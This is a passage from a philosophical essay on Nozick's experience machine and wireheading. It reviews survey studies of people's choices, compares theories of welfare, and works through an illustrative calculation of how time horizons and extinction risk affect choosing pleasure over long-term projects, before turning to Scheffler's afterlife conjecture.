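Another suggestion is that wiping your memory would in effect kill you, so you wouldn't be there to enjoy the machine. Bramble answers that life in the machine still seems less than best for people who are plugged in by others while asleep, and their memories don't need wiping. He is more sympathetic to the idea that a machine couldn't supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. But he concedes that these pleasures would have to be so valuable that nothing else in the machine could make up for their absence, and Nozick stipulated that the machine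 does supply them.

### What people choose

Nozick claimed that people would refuse to plug into his experience machine, but he did not survey them. Later researchers did, and found that most people refuse in Nozick's own version but that the answers change a great deal with the wording.

The philosopher Dan Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 16% said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. In that version people plug in for two years at a time, and 9% of the refusers said something like it would be depressing to keep coming out, a reason a hedonist could accept. Philosophers gave similar answers in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, where 13% of 1,642 respondents said they would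 enter the machine or leaned that way, and 77% said or leaned towards no.

Refusing the machine also means keeping the life you have, and people tend to keep what they have. Psychologists call this status quo bias when people have no good reason for it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other for free. Only about 10% did, although roughly half must have received the one they liked less.

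De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, therefore turned the choice round. His participants had to imagine learning that their present life was the illusion. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, an official apologises for having connected the wrong person. You can go back to your real life, or stay and forget the conversation. The participants were 72 American undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. De Brigard divided them into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about the life outside:

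- If they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine.
- If he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay.
- If they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50% chose to stay.

The prison result isn't very informative, because someone can value reality and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising. Leaving would have given these students reality and presumably more pleasure, so they should have left whether they cared only about pleasure or about both. Half of them stayed, which suggests that some cared about something else, such as keeping the life they knew. But there were only 24 students in the group, so the true share who would stay could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

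De Brigard's version has its own bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers tried to write a version in which neither option was familiar, which Rowland (2017) reprints in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one of them, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and friends, assume that the machine would never fail, and say what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". Of 82 people, 54.5% chose the machine.

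That is about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's version. Weijers had also tested two versions in between, and he broke down the difference in a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between reality and the machine for another 12. The last change was aimed most directly at status quo bias. Weijers also chose a stranger partly to reduce that bias, but together the two changes explain only 24 of the 40 points.

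In the same talk, Weijers reported a new survey of 140 American adults recruited online. He offered them a permanent place in a machine that would give them far more enjoyable experiences but no contact with real people, and 42% said they should accept. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and would never be in contact again, but that they would meet improved copies of them in their own machine. Of this second group, 68% said they should accept.

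In Weijers's first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that reality matters less to people than continuing to experience their existing relationships. But the increase from 42% to 68% is also what we should expect if many people value real relationships, because in the second survey those relationships are over whichever option you choose. Someone who cared about her actual children and hardly anything else would refuse the first machine, because it would take her away from them, and might well accept the second because she had already lost them.

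Rowland also objects that participants in the Boris study may have thought reality was good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. To test this, Rowland made the two lives equally happy in an online survey of 81 people, and 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that life there would be safer or more pleasant.

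Making the lives equally happy creates what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure counts should choose it for him, in case they are wrong. Rowland also gave participants no way to answer that the lives were equally good, but he did ask them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. That is some evidence against hedonism, although it doesn't show how much pleasure people think reality is worth.

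A better test would make people give something up. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered a design that does this. Participants choose between objects for another person, knowing which one he prefers. His beliefs about what he is getting stay the same whatever they choose. Researchers can then ask how much money he would have to receive to make up for getting the object he doesn't prefer.

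Most of these studies are about a whole simulated life, so we can't learn much about wireheading from them. Two others come closer. Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. But she asked about everyone's future, so participants may have been judging whether it would be right rather than whether each user would be well off.

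Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants accepted a machine, 53% accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences without changing how they perceived the world, and 89% accepted a pill that improved their general functioning. People seem to mind artificial pleasure much less when they can keep the rest of their lives. An hour with a droud in the evening is more like the first pill, whereas Jennison's weeks in the armchair are more like Inglis's machine.

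### What status quo bias can and cannot explain

Status quo bias probably explains part of the refusal that Nozick predicted. If people refused only because they valued reality, reversing the starting point should make little difference, and De Brigard's students should have been keener on the real life in Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk. He also points to users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users know their world is virtual and share it with real people, so their example tells us little about being deceived and alone.

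The bias can't explain why 45% of people chose reality for Boris. He was a stranger, the two lives were equally familiar to him, and life in the machine was far more enjoyable. If they had all judged his welfare by pleasure alone and followed the instructions, nearly all should have chosen the machine.

"Status quo bias" may also be the wrong name for some of the choices it does explain. Basil Smith argued that people who decline to swap lives want to keep particular things they value, including the people they know. A father who won't exchange his daughter for a more entertaining child isn't making the same mistake as a student who keeps a mug because it came first.

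Throwing out every refusal as biased would remove some evidence against hedonism without adding any for it. Asking experts instead doesn't help much, since Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that disregarded the story or added something to it.

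### Three theories and two devices

Hedonism gives the simplest verdict. A life in the machine is better for you than a life outside if it contains more pleasure, after subtracting pain, and the same goes for the wire. So if the wire's pleasure is stronger than anything in the machine, then the wire is better for you, even though you do nothing and the machine at least lets you seem to write a poem. A hedonist should say that Jennison's last weeks may have been the best of his life, and that the harm was in the starvation, which cost him all the pleasure he could have had later. (This assumes that the current never loses its effect.)

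Desire theories usually count against the machine, because most people want real friends and achievements, which the machine doesn't provide. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives one reason for accepting such a theory, based on the philosopher Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must be connected to what they value. Hedonism can fail this test when people care much more about something other than pleasure.

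But desire theories also imply that the machine is good for anyone who wants nothing except pleasant experiences. Bramble says that when we meet people who would happily plug in, we tend to think they are making a mistake, and he concludes that Nozick's machine is as much a problem for desire theories as for hedonism. I would put it less strongly, because the wish to plug in looks sensible for someone in constant pain. Bramble's reaction is most natural when the person would be giving up a decent life.

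The mother's case raises another difficulty. She wants her children to thrive, and they may go on thriving while she floats in a tank, experiencing life with copies of them. On the simplest desire theory, her life then goes well in that respect, although she knows nothing about her real children. Only her wish to be part of their lives goes unfulfilled.

On a desire theory, whether the wire is good for her depends on what it does to her desires. If it doesn't change them, she gets the pleasure she wants but loses the things she would have had to work for. If it changes them until she wants only the current, she has everything she wants. Philosophers have imagined a "desire machine" that deliberately rewrites a person's desires to fit the world as it is. A desire theorist has to say whether the earlier or the later desires count. Gandhi's present desires decide whether he takes the murder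 pill, but they may not be the right measure of how well his later life goes for him.

Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and, in most cases, pleasure. Nozick's machine provides pleasure and little else, but a different machine might provide more of these goods. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a virtual world shared by all its users, who make real choices there and form friendships with each other. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and skill as climbing the mountain in Tanzania, and is just as risky within that world. Crisp doubts it matters for welfare whether the mountain is made of rock. He thinks the real question is whether anything besides pleasure is good for us, and that philosophers could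 have asked it without the machine.

The wire can't be improved in a similar way, because a wire that supplied friends and mountains would be a machine. Someone who accepts an objective list should therefore usually think the wire worse than a good machine, even if the wire's pleasure is more intense. But if pleasure is on the list, the wire is still good for its user in one way. Enough pleasure might outweigh everything the wire lacks, though the list alone doesn't determine how much would be enough.

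### What is best for me and what I value

Suppose the mother decides that the hedonists are right and that the droud would give her the best life she could have. She can still refuse it, because her children need her and she cares more about them than about having that life. She made the same kind of choice when she took the night shifts.

To show that she ought to accept, a hedonist would need a premise that hedonism about welfare doesn't include, such as that people only ever have reason to do what is best for themselves. Silverstein distinguishes hedonism about welfare from psychological hedonism, the view that people can desire only pleasure, and from rational hedonism, the view that people have reason to pursue only pleasure. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two. Silverstein also quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner's suggestion that welfare may be only "one dimension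 of the value of a life". A life on the wire could therefore be good for the person living it but poor in other ways.

Even people who think pleasure is the only good needn't plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible for everyone should stay out if she could persuade two others to enter, since two blissful lives contain more happiness than one.

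Many people in the experiments gave reasons like the mother's. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. Researchers count such answers as failures to follow the instructions, and they are right to do so when testing hedonism. But a person deciding whether to use a real droud hasn't been told to ignore her family, and reasons like these may be the best she has.

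Those reasons depend on her children needing something that only people outside can give them. Nozick's friendly aliens would offer the children machines too, and Silverstein observes that if hedonism is true, nobody could do anything for them that the machines don't already do. If the mother wanted only that her children's lives go well for them, she would then have no reason to keep any of the family out. To refuse even then, she would have to value something about them besides their welfare, such as her daughter really doing the job she hoped for and not just seeming to. She can value that without proving it makes her daughter better off.

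## How the length of time enters the calculation

The choice is easy for a mother who cares only about her children, and for someone who cares only about pleasure. Most people care about both and must decide how much of one to give up for the other. The objector in the forum exchange thought that people who decide this differently might just be at different points on the same curve. That would be true if they had the same values and disagreed only about how long the things they value will last. A small calculation shows how such a curve could arise and why some people aren't on it.

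### The marsh and the droud

Suppose the mother has exactly 50 years to live. A marsh beside her village would make good farmland. Draining it would take her 20 years, and the land would then help feed her children and their descendants until the family dies out in year T, after her own death. She cares about her own pleasure and her family's welfare, and she can weigh both in the same units. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

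- If she spends her life on the droud, she gets 10 units of pleasure a year, or 500 in all, and the marsh stays a marsh.
- If she drains the marsh, she gets 4 units of pleasure a year, or 200 in all. The farm also does 2 units of good a year from year 20 to year T, which comes to 2(T − 20).

Draining the marsh is better when

200 + 2(T − 20) > 500,

which means when T is greater than 170.

| The family dies out in year | Droud | Marsh | Better choice |
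| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 500 | 360 | Droud |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,160 | Marsh |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20,160 | Marsh |

So a horizon can reverse the choice, at least for an agent like this one. A year-by-year comparison of the two lives shows why this happens at 170. While she is draining the marsh, she falls 6 units a year behind what the droud would have given her. For the next 30 years the farm is working, and she falls behind by only 4 units a year. By her death the shortfall is 240 units. The droud would have stopped then, but the farm goes on doing 2 units of good a year, so it makes up the shortfall 120 years after she dies.

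Her own lifespan has the opposite effect to the family's, because the droud's lead over the farm grows for as long as she lives. If she had only 25 years left, the farm would need to last until year 95 to be the better choice. If she had 100 years left, it would need to last until year 320. If she lived as long as the family did, the droud would be better at every length, because the farm's 4 units of pleasure and 2 of good add up to less than the droud's 10.

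That result depends on her draining one marsh and then stopping. Suppose she drained another every 20 years, and each new farm added 2 units of good a year. By year 80 she would have four farms and would be gaining 12 units a year against the droud's 10. By year 140 she would have made up her earlier shortfall. A very long life therefore favours the droud if her work produces a fixed stream of benefits, and the work if its results accumulate.

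### Why the choice reverses

Suppose there were no delay, and draining the marsh were enjoyable and useful from the first morning. It yields 11 units a year, counting pleasure and good together, the droud yields 10, and both stop at the same moment. The marsh is better whether they stop after a day or after a million years. If it yielded 9 units, the droud would be better over any length of time. A shorter horizon reduces both totals in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

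The order also stays the same if she gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones, at any yearly discount rate. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord asks whether everyone can agree on a class of long-term comparisons, whatever they think about discounting. This comparison is a very simple example.

The length of time can change the choice only if the real pursuit is ahead of the droud in some years and behind it in others. If the pursuit is behind at first and ahead later, it becomes the better choice when the horizon is long enough for the later gains to outweigh the early losses. If it starts well and becomes tedious, a longer horizon could favour the droud instead.

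In the marsh example, most of the 170 years are needed for good to accumulate after the mother's death, and the delay adds only 20. If the farm had produced food from the first day, with everything else unchanged, the crossover would have come at year 150. But a delay can be enough to reverse a choice by itself. Suppose the mother and her family will all die at the same time, and the farm does 8 units of good a year instead of 2. She falls 120 units behind the droud during the draining and then makes up 2 a year, so draining the marsh is better only if they all live past year 80.

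A short horizon therefore isn't by itself a reason to choose the droud. It rules out projects that take a long time to become worth the effort, such as draining marshes, but some of the things people value are worthwhile sooner. Anyone who argues from a short horizon to the droud has to show that nothing else the mother could do would be worth the effort by the time she ran out of time.

### People on different curves

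Two people can agree on all the dates and still make different choices about the marsh, because they may weigh their families' good differently against their own pleasure. Suppose a neighbour with the same choice values a unit of good to her family at only a tenth of a unit of her own pleasure. Her crossover comes at year 1,520. If both women expect their families to last 1,000 years, the mother will drain her marsh and the neighbour will buy a droud.

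This seems closer to what happened in the forum exchange, where the commenters disagreed about the same few centuries. At best, their curves had the same shape but crossed at different places.

Some agents have no crossover. A reward maximiser gives the farm no weight, so it prefers the droud at every T. A purely world-directed agent counts only the good done to her family, so the droud is worth zero to her. The farm is worth 19,960 units to her if the family lasts 10,000 years, and 2 units if the family dies out in year 21, one year after the draining is finished. Both values are above zero, so she drains the marsh in either case.

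If the family will die out before year 20, the farm is worth nothing to her either. She then has no reason to drain the marsh, but she hasn't gained a reason to use the droud, which is still worth zero. She is indifferent between the droud, the marsh and counting pebbles. Being unable to save anything she cares about doesn't by itself give her a reason to choose pleasure. A person who would choose the droud after losing everything else must already give some weight to pleasure, which their other values used to outweigh.

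### When nobody knows the date

In real life nobody tells the mother that her family will die out in year 170. Suppose instead that there is a constant risk, h per year, of a disaster that ends the family line. The chance that the family survives to year t is then e^(−ht), and the expected good from the farm in that year is 2e^(−ht). Adding this up from year 20 onwards gives

2e^(−20h)/h.

With a constant risk, the family always has an average of 1/h years left, so if it reaches year 20, the farm will do an average of 2/h units of good. The formula multiplies this by e^(−20h), the chance of reaching year 20.

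The droud still gives 300 more units of pleasure, so the farm is better only if its expected good exceeds 300 units. This happens when h, the annual risk, is below about 0.59%. The expected good is 164 units at a risk of 1%, so the droud is better, but it rises to 362 units at 0.5%, which makes the farm better.

At a risk of 0.59% a year, the family lasts 169 years on average, almost the same as the fixed date of 170. But it has only about a 37% chance of lasting that long, so a mother who drains the marsh at this level of risk will probably do worse than she would have with the droud. The gamble breaks even on average because in a minority of cases the family lasts for many centuries. Someone who dislikes gambles that usually lose might want a much lower risk before draining the marsh.

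The crossover also depends on whether the disaster would kill the mother. It is 0.59% if she would survive and live out her 50 years. If the disaster would kill her too, it would also cut short her pleasure from the droud, and the crossover rises to about 0.69%. A danger she shares with her family therefore gives her slightly less reason to choose the droud than one that threatens only them.

The risk may also change over time. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy article on the value of reducing the risk of human extinction, discusses the "time of perils" hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity's risk is high now but will fall to a low level if we get through the next few centuries. Suppose the mother's family likewise faces a risk of 1% a year for the first century and 0.1% a year after that. If the risk stayed at 1%, the droud would be the better choice.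 Because the risk falls, the farm is better, with an expected good of about 826 units, nearly all of it from the 37% chance that the family reaches the safer period.

*High risk, low reward* gives reasons to doubt that humanity's period of high extinction risk will pass. For example, settling other planets is a commonly suggested safeguard that would help against asteroids, but it is hard to see why an engineered disease that killed everyone on Earth would spare a few colonists on Mars.

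If the mother doesn't know what the risk is, she should work out the expected good under each estimate and average those results, rather than average the estimates themselves. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions a disagreement between two economists over the yearly chance of human extinction. Nicholas Stern put it at 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times lower. Suppose she has the same doubt about her family and gives equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01%. The farm's expected good is 1,960 units on the first estimate and 19,960 on the second, which averages to 10,960. A single risk of about 0.018% would produce the same result, and that is lower than the estimates' average of 0.055%. The lower estimate counts for more because nearly all the long futures come from it.

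### Risk of loss and impatience

Multiplying the good in year t by e^(−ht) is the same as discounting the future at a rate of h a year, as economists do. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner study where such a rate comes from. In an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they note that a constant yearly risk of extinction can be added to the discount rate a society already uses.

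Part of that existing rate may be pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. Pure time preference and a risk of loss have the same effect in the formula, but they are different reasons for discounting, and the mother should respond to them differently.

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, argued that people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, often that distant effects are less likely to happen. He used the example of deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs more than a quarter of a billion deaths in 400 years. (Parfit's own figure, a billion, is too high, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) We might expect somebody to find a remedy for radiation long before then, which would be a good reason to worry less about the distant deaths because they would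 be less likely to happen. Any that did happen would be as bad as a death next year. Parfit added that nobody proposes to care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance.

He also pointed out that a discount for time can give the wrong answer even on the discounter's own assumptions, because many predictions become more likely the further ahead they reach. Each year, the chance that the mother's family is still farming the land falls and the chance that somebody will have had to rebuild the drains rises, but a discount for time shrinks both.

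If the mother discounts the farm because of the risk, she should give it more weight on learning that the valley is safer than she thought, but if she is merely impatient, she has no reason to become less so. A flood bank that cut the risk from 1% a year to 0.5% would also make the marsh worth draining.

The two reasons also differ when there is no uncertainty. If everyone knows that the family will last until year 1,000 and no longer, risk gives the mother no reason to count year 900 for less than year 30, but impatience still does. In Growiec and Prettner's model, too, extinction has no effect on the discount rate once people know when it will happen.

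A high enough discount rate removes the crossover. Suppose there is no risk, but the mother discounts everything, including her own pleasure, by 1% a year. The droud's lead in pleasure shrinks from 300 units to 236. All the good the farm could do from year 20 onward, even if it lasted forever, adds up to only 164 units, so she would choose the droud even if she knew that the family would never die out.

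### Caring less about distant descendants

Many philosophers think that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on how a person is related to those her actions affect. A mother, for example, may reasonably care more about her son than about a descendant in the year 3000, although a stranger would have no reason to prefer either.

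Parfit accepted that we may give some priority to our own children, but he didn't think this could justify an ordinary discount rate. Our concern might shrink between our children and our grandchildren, but he doubted that it should still shrink between the fifteenth generation and the sixteenth. He also thought this sort of priority doesn't extend to grave harms, since a government shouldn't move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Mogensen argues that neither objection succeeds.

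Whether the mother's concern levels off makes a great difference. If she gives full weight to the good the farm does until year 100 and a tenth of the weight to everything after that, the crossover still comes, but in year 800 instead of year 170. If her concern kept shrinking by 1% a year forever, a crossover might never come, however long her family lasted. So the kind of partiality Parfit accepts is compatible with the objector's view that a long enough future justifies the effort, but partiality that works like a constant discount rate may not be.

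### Which risk to use

HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) tells British officials how to compare costs and benefits in different years. Its discount rate includes 0.5% a year for pure time preference and 1% for "catastrophic risk". For projects that run for more than 50 years, officials must repeat the calculation without pure time preference, because the Treasury accepts Stern's conclusion that this preference isn't an ethical basis for taking large amounts of wealth from future people.

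The Treasury's 1% is the wrong figure for the marsh calculation, so it doesn't show that everyone should buy a droud. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) say that the current figure mixes existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They would keep the 1%, but as an allowance for most public projects bringing the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Taken literally as a chance of losing everything, 1% a year would mean a 63% chance within a century. *High risk, low reward* treats 20% a century, or only about 0.22% a year, as a pessimistic figure for humanity.

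But a family, a language or a village can die out while humanity survives. If the mother values something narrower than human survival, the risk to it will be higher than the risk to the species, perhaps much higher. Someone who cares about human beings in general can use the lower figure, and on these numbers has a stronger case for the marsh.

The mother's discount rate for the farm should not include her own mortality. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts for both extinction and her own death, because either would end her enjoyment. Someone who cares equally about every generation of a family of constant size discounts only for extinction, because each member who dies is replaced by a new one to whom the farm is just as useful.

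Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and have less incentive to invest in preventing extinction. That is right about investments like the marsh, whose benefits come late and which don't change the risk, but less clearly right about efforts to reduce the risk, like the flood bank. According to *High risk, low reward*, if every century has the same value and the same risk, halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2% to begin with. Greater danger therefore neither weakens nor strengthens the case for such efforts. Growiec and Prettner themselves make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

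### Adding pleasure to good, and year to year

All these results assume that the mother can weigh her pleasure against her family's good on one scale. She may only be able to do this roughly. If she thinks a unit of the family's good is worth somewhere between half a unit and two units of her pleasure, her crossover lies anywhere between year 95 and year 320, and the calculation doesn't settle what she should do for a family that lasts 200 years. If she thinks the two can't be compared at all, there is no crossover. And if any benefit to her family matters more to her than any amount of pleasure, she should drain the marsh if she expects it to feed anyone.

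The results also assume that value adds up over time, so that ten centuries of farming are worth about ten times as much as one. Someone who thinks that only permanent things matter will reject this. A milder view is that each further century adds less than the one before. If each counts for half as much as the last, the crossover comes at year 280, but the farm's total can never exceed 360 units. A family that lasts 10 million years is then hardly better than one that lasts 1,000. (The sums also use calendar years, and they would need changing for an agent who could alter how long its pleasure seemed to last.)

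If the family grows, the mother has to decide whether to add up welfare across people as well as years. Growiec and Prettner show that when a population grows fast enough to outweigh the risk of extinction, expected total welfare has no upper limit. A mother who cared about that total would drain the marsh however much pleasure the droud gave her. If she cared instead about the family's average welfare in each year, a larger family would add nothing, and she would again compare 300 units of pleasure with 2e^(−20h)/h.

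## If everything one values is about to end

The marsh calculation changed only the date on which the family died out. It assumed that the mother would get 4 units of pleasure a year from her work, however little time her family had left. But if she learned that everyone would soon be gone, she might stop enjoying her work, and perhaps her meals too. An approaching end could then favour the droud by making the years before it less pleasant, as well as by cutting off the years after it.

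### The asteroid and the last generation

In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) asked how people would react to the end of humanity if it didn't shorten their own lives. He imagined someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He expected most people in this position to feel deep dismay and to lose interest in much of what they were doing. He thought few would dismiss the disaster on the grounds that they would already be dead, or calculate whether the end of all torture made up for the end of all joy.

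His main example was cancer research. He said a project is vulnerable if its success may lie far in the future, or if its value comes from benefiting large numbers of people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable in both ways, because the asteroid may well arrive before a cure is found, and even a cure discovered tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Draining the marsh is vulnerable in both ways too.

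People don't always give up on goals they can't reach. Cancer researchers, for example, work cheerfully towards a cure that they don't expect to live to see. Their work would become pointless if everyone else died, but not if only they did. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after one's own death the collective afterlife, and he concluded that in this respect it matters more to us than our own survival.

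The asteroid would also kill people we love, which is enough to horrify anyone. To set this aside, he turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Humanity will die out as the last generation grows old, but nobody has to die early. He also considered whether people would mind only because there would be no one to look after them in old age. If so, having robot carers should leave them calm about the end of humanity, and he did not believe it would.

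Scheffler predicted that people in this infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He called this the afterlife conjecture. He had no data to support it, but said that it seemed plausible, hoped his audience would agree, and took it as true for the rest of the lectures.

The conjecture leaves open whether people would be right to lose confidence. Scheffler thought they would be right about cancer research, but was unsure about the historian who abandons a study of Bulgarian military history. Perhaps the study would be as valuable as ever and abandoning it would be a mistake.

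### Wanting to preserve what one values

Part of the dismay comes from what valuing something involves. On Scheffler's account, someone who values a thing believes it is worthwhile, is emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and sees reasons to act on its behalf. Normally these include reasons to preserve it. Since people die, they write wills and take part in traditions so that others will keep looking after what they cared about. Many also hope to be remembered for a while. This makes the future seem, in his words, "more like a party one had to leave early". The end of humanity defeats all these efforts.

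Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that valuing a thing requires wanting to preserve it. Someone can value childhood as a stage of life without wanting to remain a child for ever. Cholbi finds the converse more plausible, that wanting to preserve a thing requires valuing it.

If he is right, our being unable to preserve something doesn't show that it has lost its value. Even if Scheffler is right, the mother loses only some of her reasons. She can't arrange for her children to thrive after the asteroid hits, but she can still help them until then.

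Seana Shiffrin, who commented on the lectures in the published book, explained the dismay differently. According to the reading notes in *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thought that people would mourn the loss of the general human practice of valuing things more than the ruin of particular projects. This would explain why the infertile world seems terrible even to someone whose own projects are nearly finished. It also gives that person a reason to be wary of wireheading, because someone who spent their last thirty years wireheading and cared about nothing else would have given up the practice of valuing things thirty years early.

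### Whether people would lose heart

Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, thought the conjecture covered too much. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* quotes him as saying that making a painting or a string quartet could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around to admire the work after doomsday. He made the same exception for anything else we value for its own sake.

Altshuler replies that valuing philosophy is different from being willing to do the hard work of writing it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the island will sink into the sea soon after his death. Altshuler suspects that most of us wouldn't write a reply to Scheffler in that situation. But the island has no readers in the present either, so the example mainly shows that writers want an audience. Altshuler sees this difficulty and suggests that people need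 approval to last, because otherwise they can't distinguish good work from a passing fad. That may be true of some philosophers, but it seems less true of someone who plays the violin for her friends.

He has a better objection to the claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We have always known that we will die, so we choose projects that we can finish in one lifetime or hand on to others. We haven't adapted in the same way to the end of humanity. A fair comparison would need people who had always believed they were immortal and suddenly learned that they weren't. Someone who had planned to record the death of every star would presumably be distressed to learn that they would die before finishing.

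In Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston argued that something can be necessary for everything we care about without mattering more than those things. Without the Big Bang, nobody would have children to love, but people don't care more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had already answered a similar objection about oxygen by saying that people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show how much they care about it compared with the people they know.

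These objections to the comparison don't refute the conjecture. The mother might care far more about her children than about unborn strangers and still lose heart on learning that none would be born. She might also recover, and people who grew up in an infertile world might choose projects to suit it, as mortals choose projects to suit a short life. Scheffler considered this and thought it at least as likely that they would never gain confidence in the first place, but nobody has evidence either way.

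### What surveys say about extinction

In *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 2,507 people, including British students and members of the British and American public, about human extinction. According to the British Psychological Society, almost 80% of a first group of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad, and the group strongly agreed that we have a moral obligation to prevent it.

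The researchers then gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on a thought experiment from Parfit. In the basic version, which ScienceAlert describes, people ranked three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers also asked which difference was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and extinction.

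Parfit thought the second step was far bigger because it also prevents all later generations from existing, but he correctly predicted that most people would disagree. Their answer makes sense if they were counting deaths, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second.

Schubert and colleagues also concluded that people were thinking about the immediate deaths and suffering. When asked about zebras, people were more inclined to see extinction as uniquely bad. They did find human extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

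These results don't test the afterlife conjecture, which predicts what people would stop caring about if they knew that extinction was coming. Survey participants judged how bad extinction would be compared with another disaster. Someone who thinks the first step is worse because it kills more people might still give up cancer research on learning that no more children would be born, while someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad might keep painting.

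A closer test would ask people how worthwhile it would be to do medical research, visit a friend or use a droud in an infertile world. Even then, they would only be predicting their reactions, and Scheffler admits that such predictions are unreliable.

### What would still be pleasant

If most projects lost their appeal, pleasure would seem to be what was left. Scheffler thinks the projects least likely to suffer in the asteroid scenario are "those focused on personal comfort and pleasure", but he adds that it may not be obvious what would be comforting or pleasant in such conditions.

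He takes this doubt much further when he discusses the infertile world. In James's novel, people have lost interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive that interest, hoping that the infertility is temporary. The narrator, an Oxford don called Theo Faron, tries to enjoy books, music, food, wine and nature, but he now rarely feels pleasure, and when he does, he can hardly tell it from pain.

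Scheffler suggests this might happen because we think of a good meal or a good novel as part of a good life, and perhaps also think of a life as having a place in a long chain of generations. If the chain is about to end, we can't assume the meal will be as rewarding as before.

This is the most speculative part of the lectures. A novel is not evidence of how people would behave, and Scheffler says that James's only special authority comes from having thought seriously about the question and tried to write something believable. Scheffler expects people's reactions to food, sex and art to vary, and his conjecture would still hold even if people went on enjoying them.

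Johnston thinks eating, dancing, making love and telling stories bring a joy that doesn't depend on the future. He allows that looming horror would mute people's joy in the last days, but denies that joy would be the wrong response.

The disagreement matters for wireheading because the droud works differently from a meal or a piece of music. Theo's enjoyment depends partly on what he thinks about the thing he is enjoying, so a bleak thought can spoil it. The droud doesn't require him to find anything worthwhile. If it works as Niven imagined, the current produces pleasure whatever Theo believes about the future. (Whether a real electrode would do this for someone in despair is a medical question.)

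So if James is right, an approaching end makes the wire more attractive compared with everything else. Suppose the mother's pleasure in her work falls from 4 units a year to 1, while the droud still gives 10. The droud's lead in pleasure grows from 6 units a year to 9. If her work also does 7 units of good a year for other people, she might have refused the droud before, but she would accept it now.

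A short horizon alone couldn't have this effect. The best explanation of the objector's concession about "some wire-heading" may be that someone who expected everything to disappear tomorrow might be too miserable to enjoy anything else.

### From pointless projects to the wire

Someone in the infertile world might reason as follows:

1. Humanity will die out soon after my death.
2. My projects have therefore lost their point.
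3. Pleasure hasn't lost its point, because it doesn't depend on what happens after my death.
4. If only one thing still has a point, I should pursue it.
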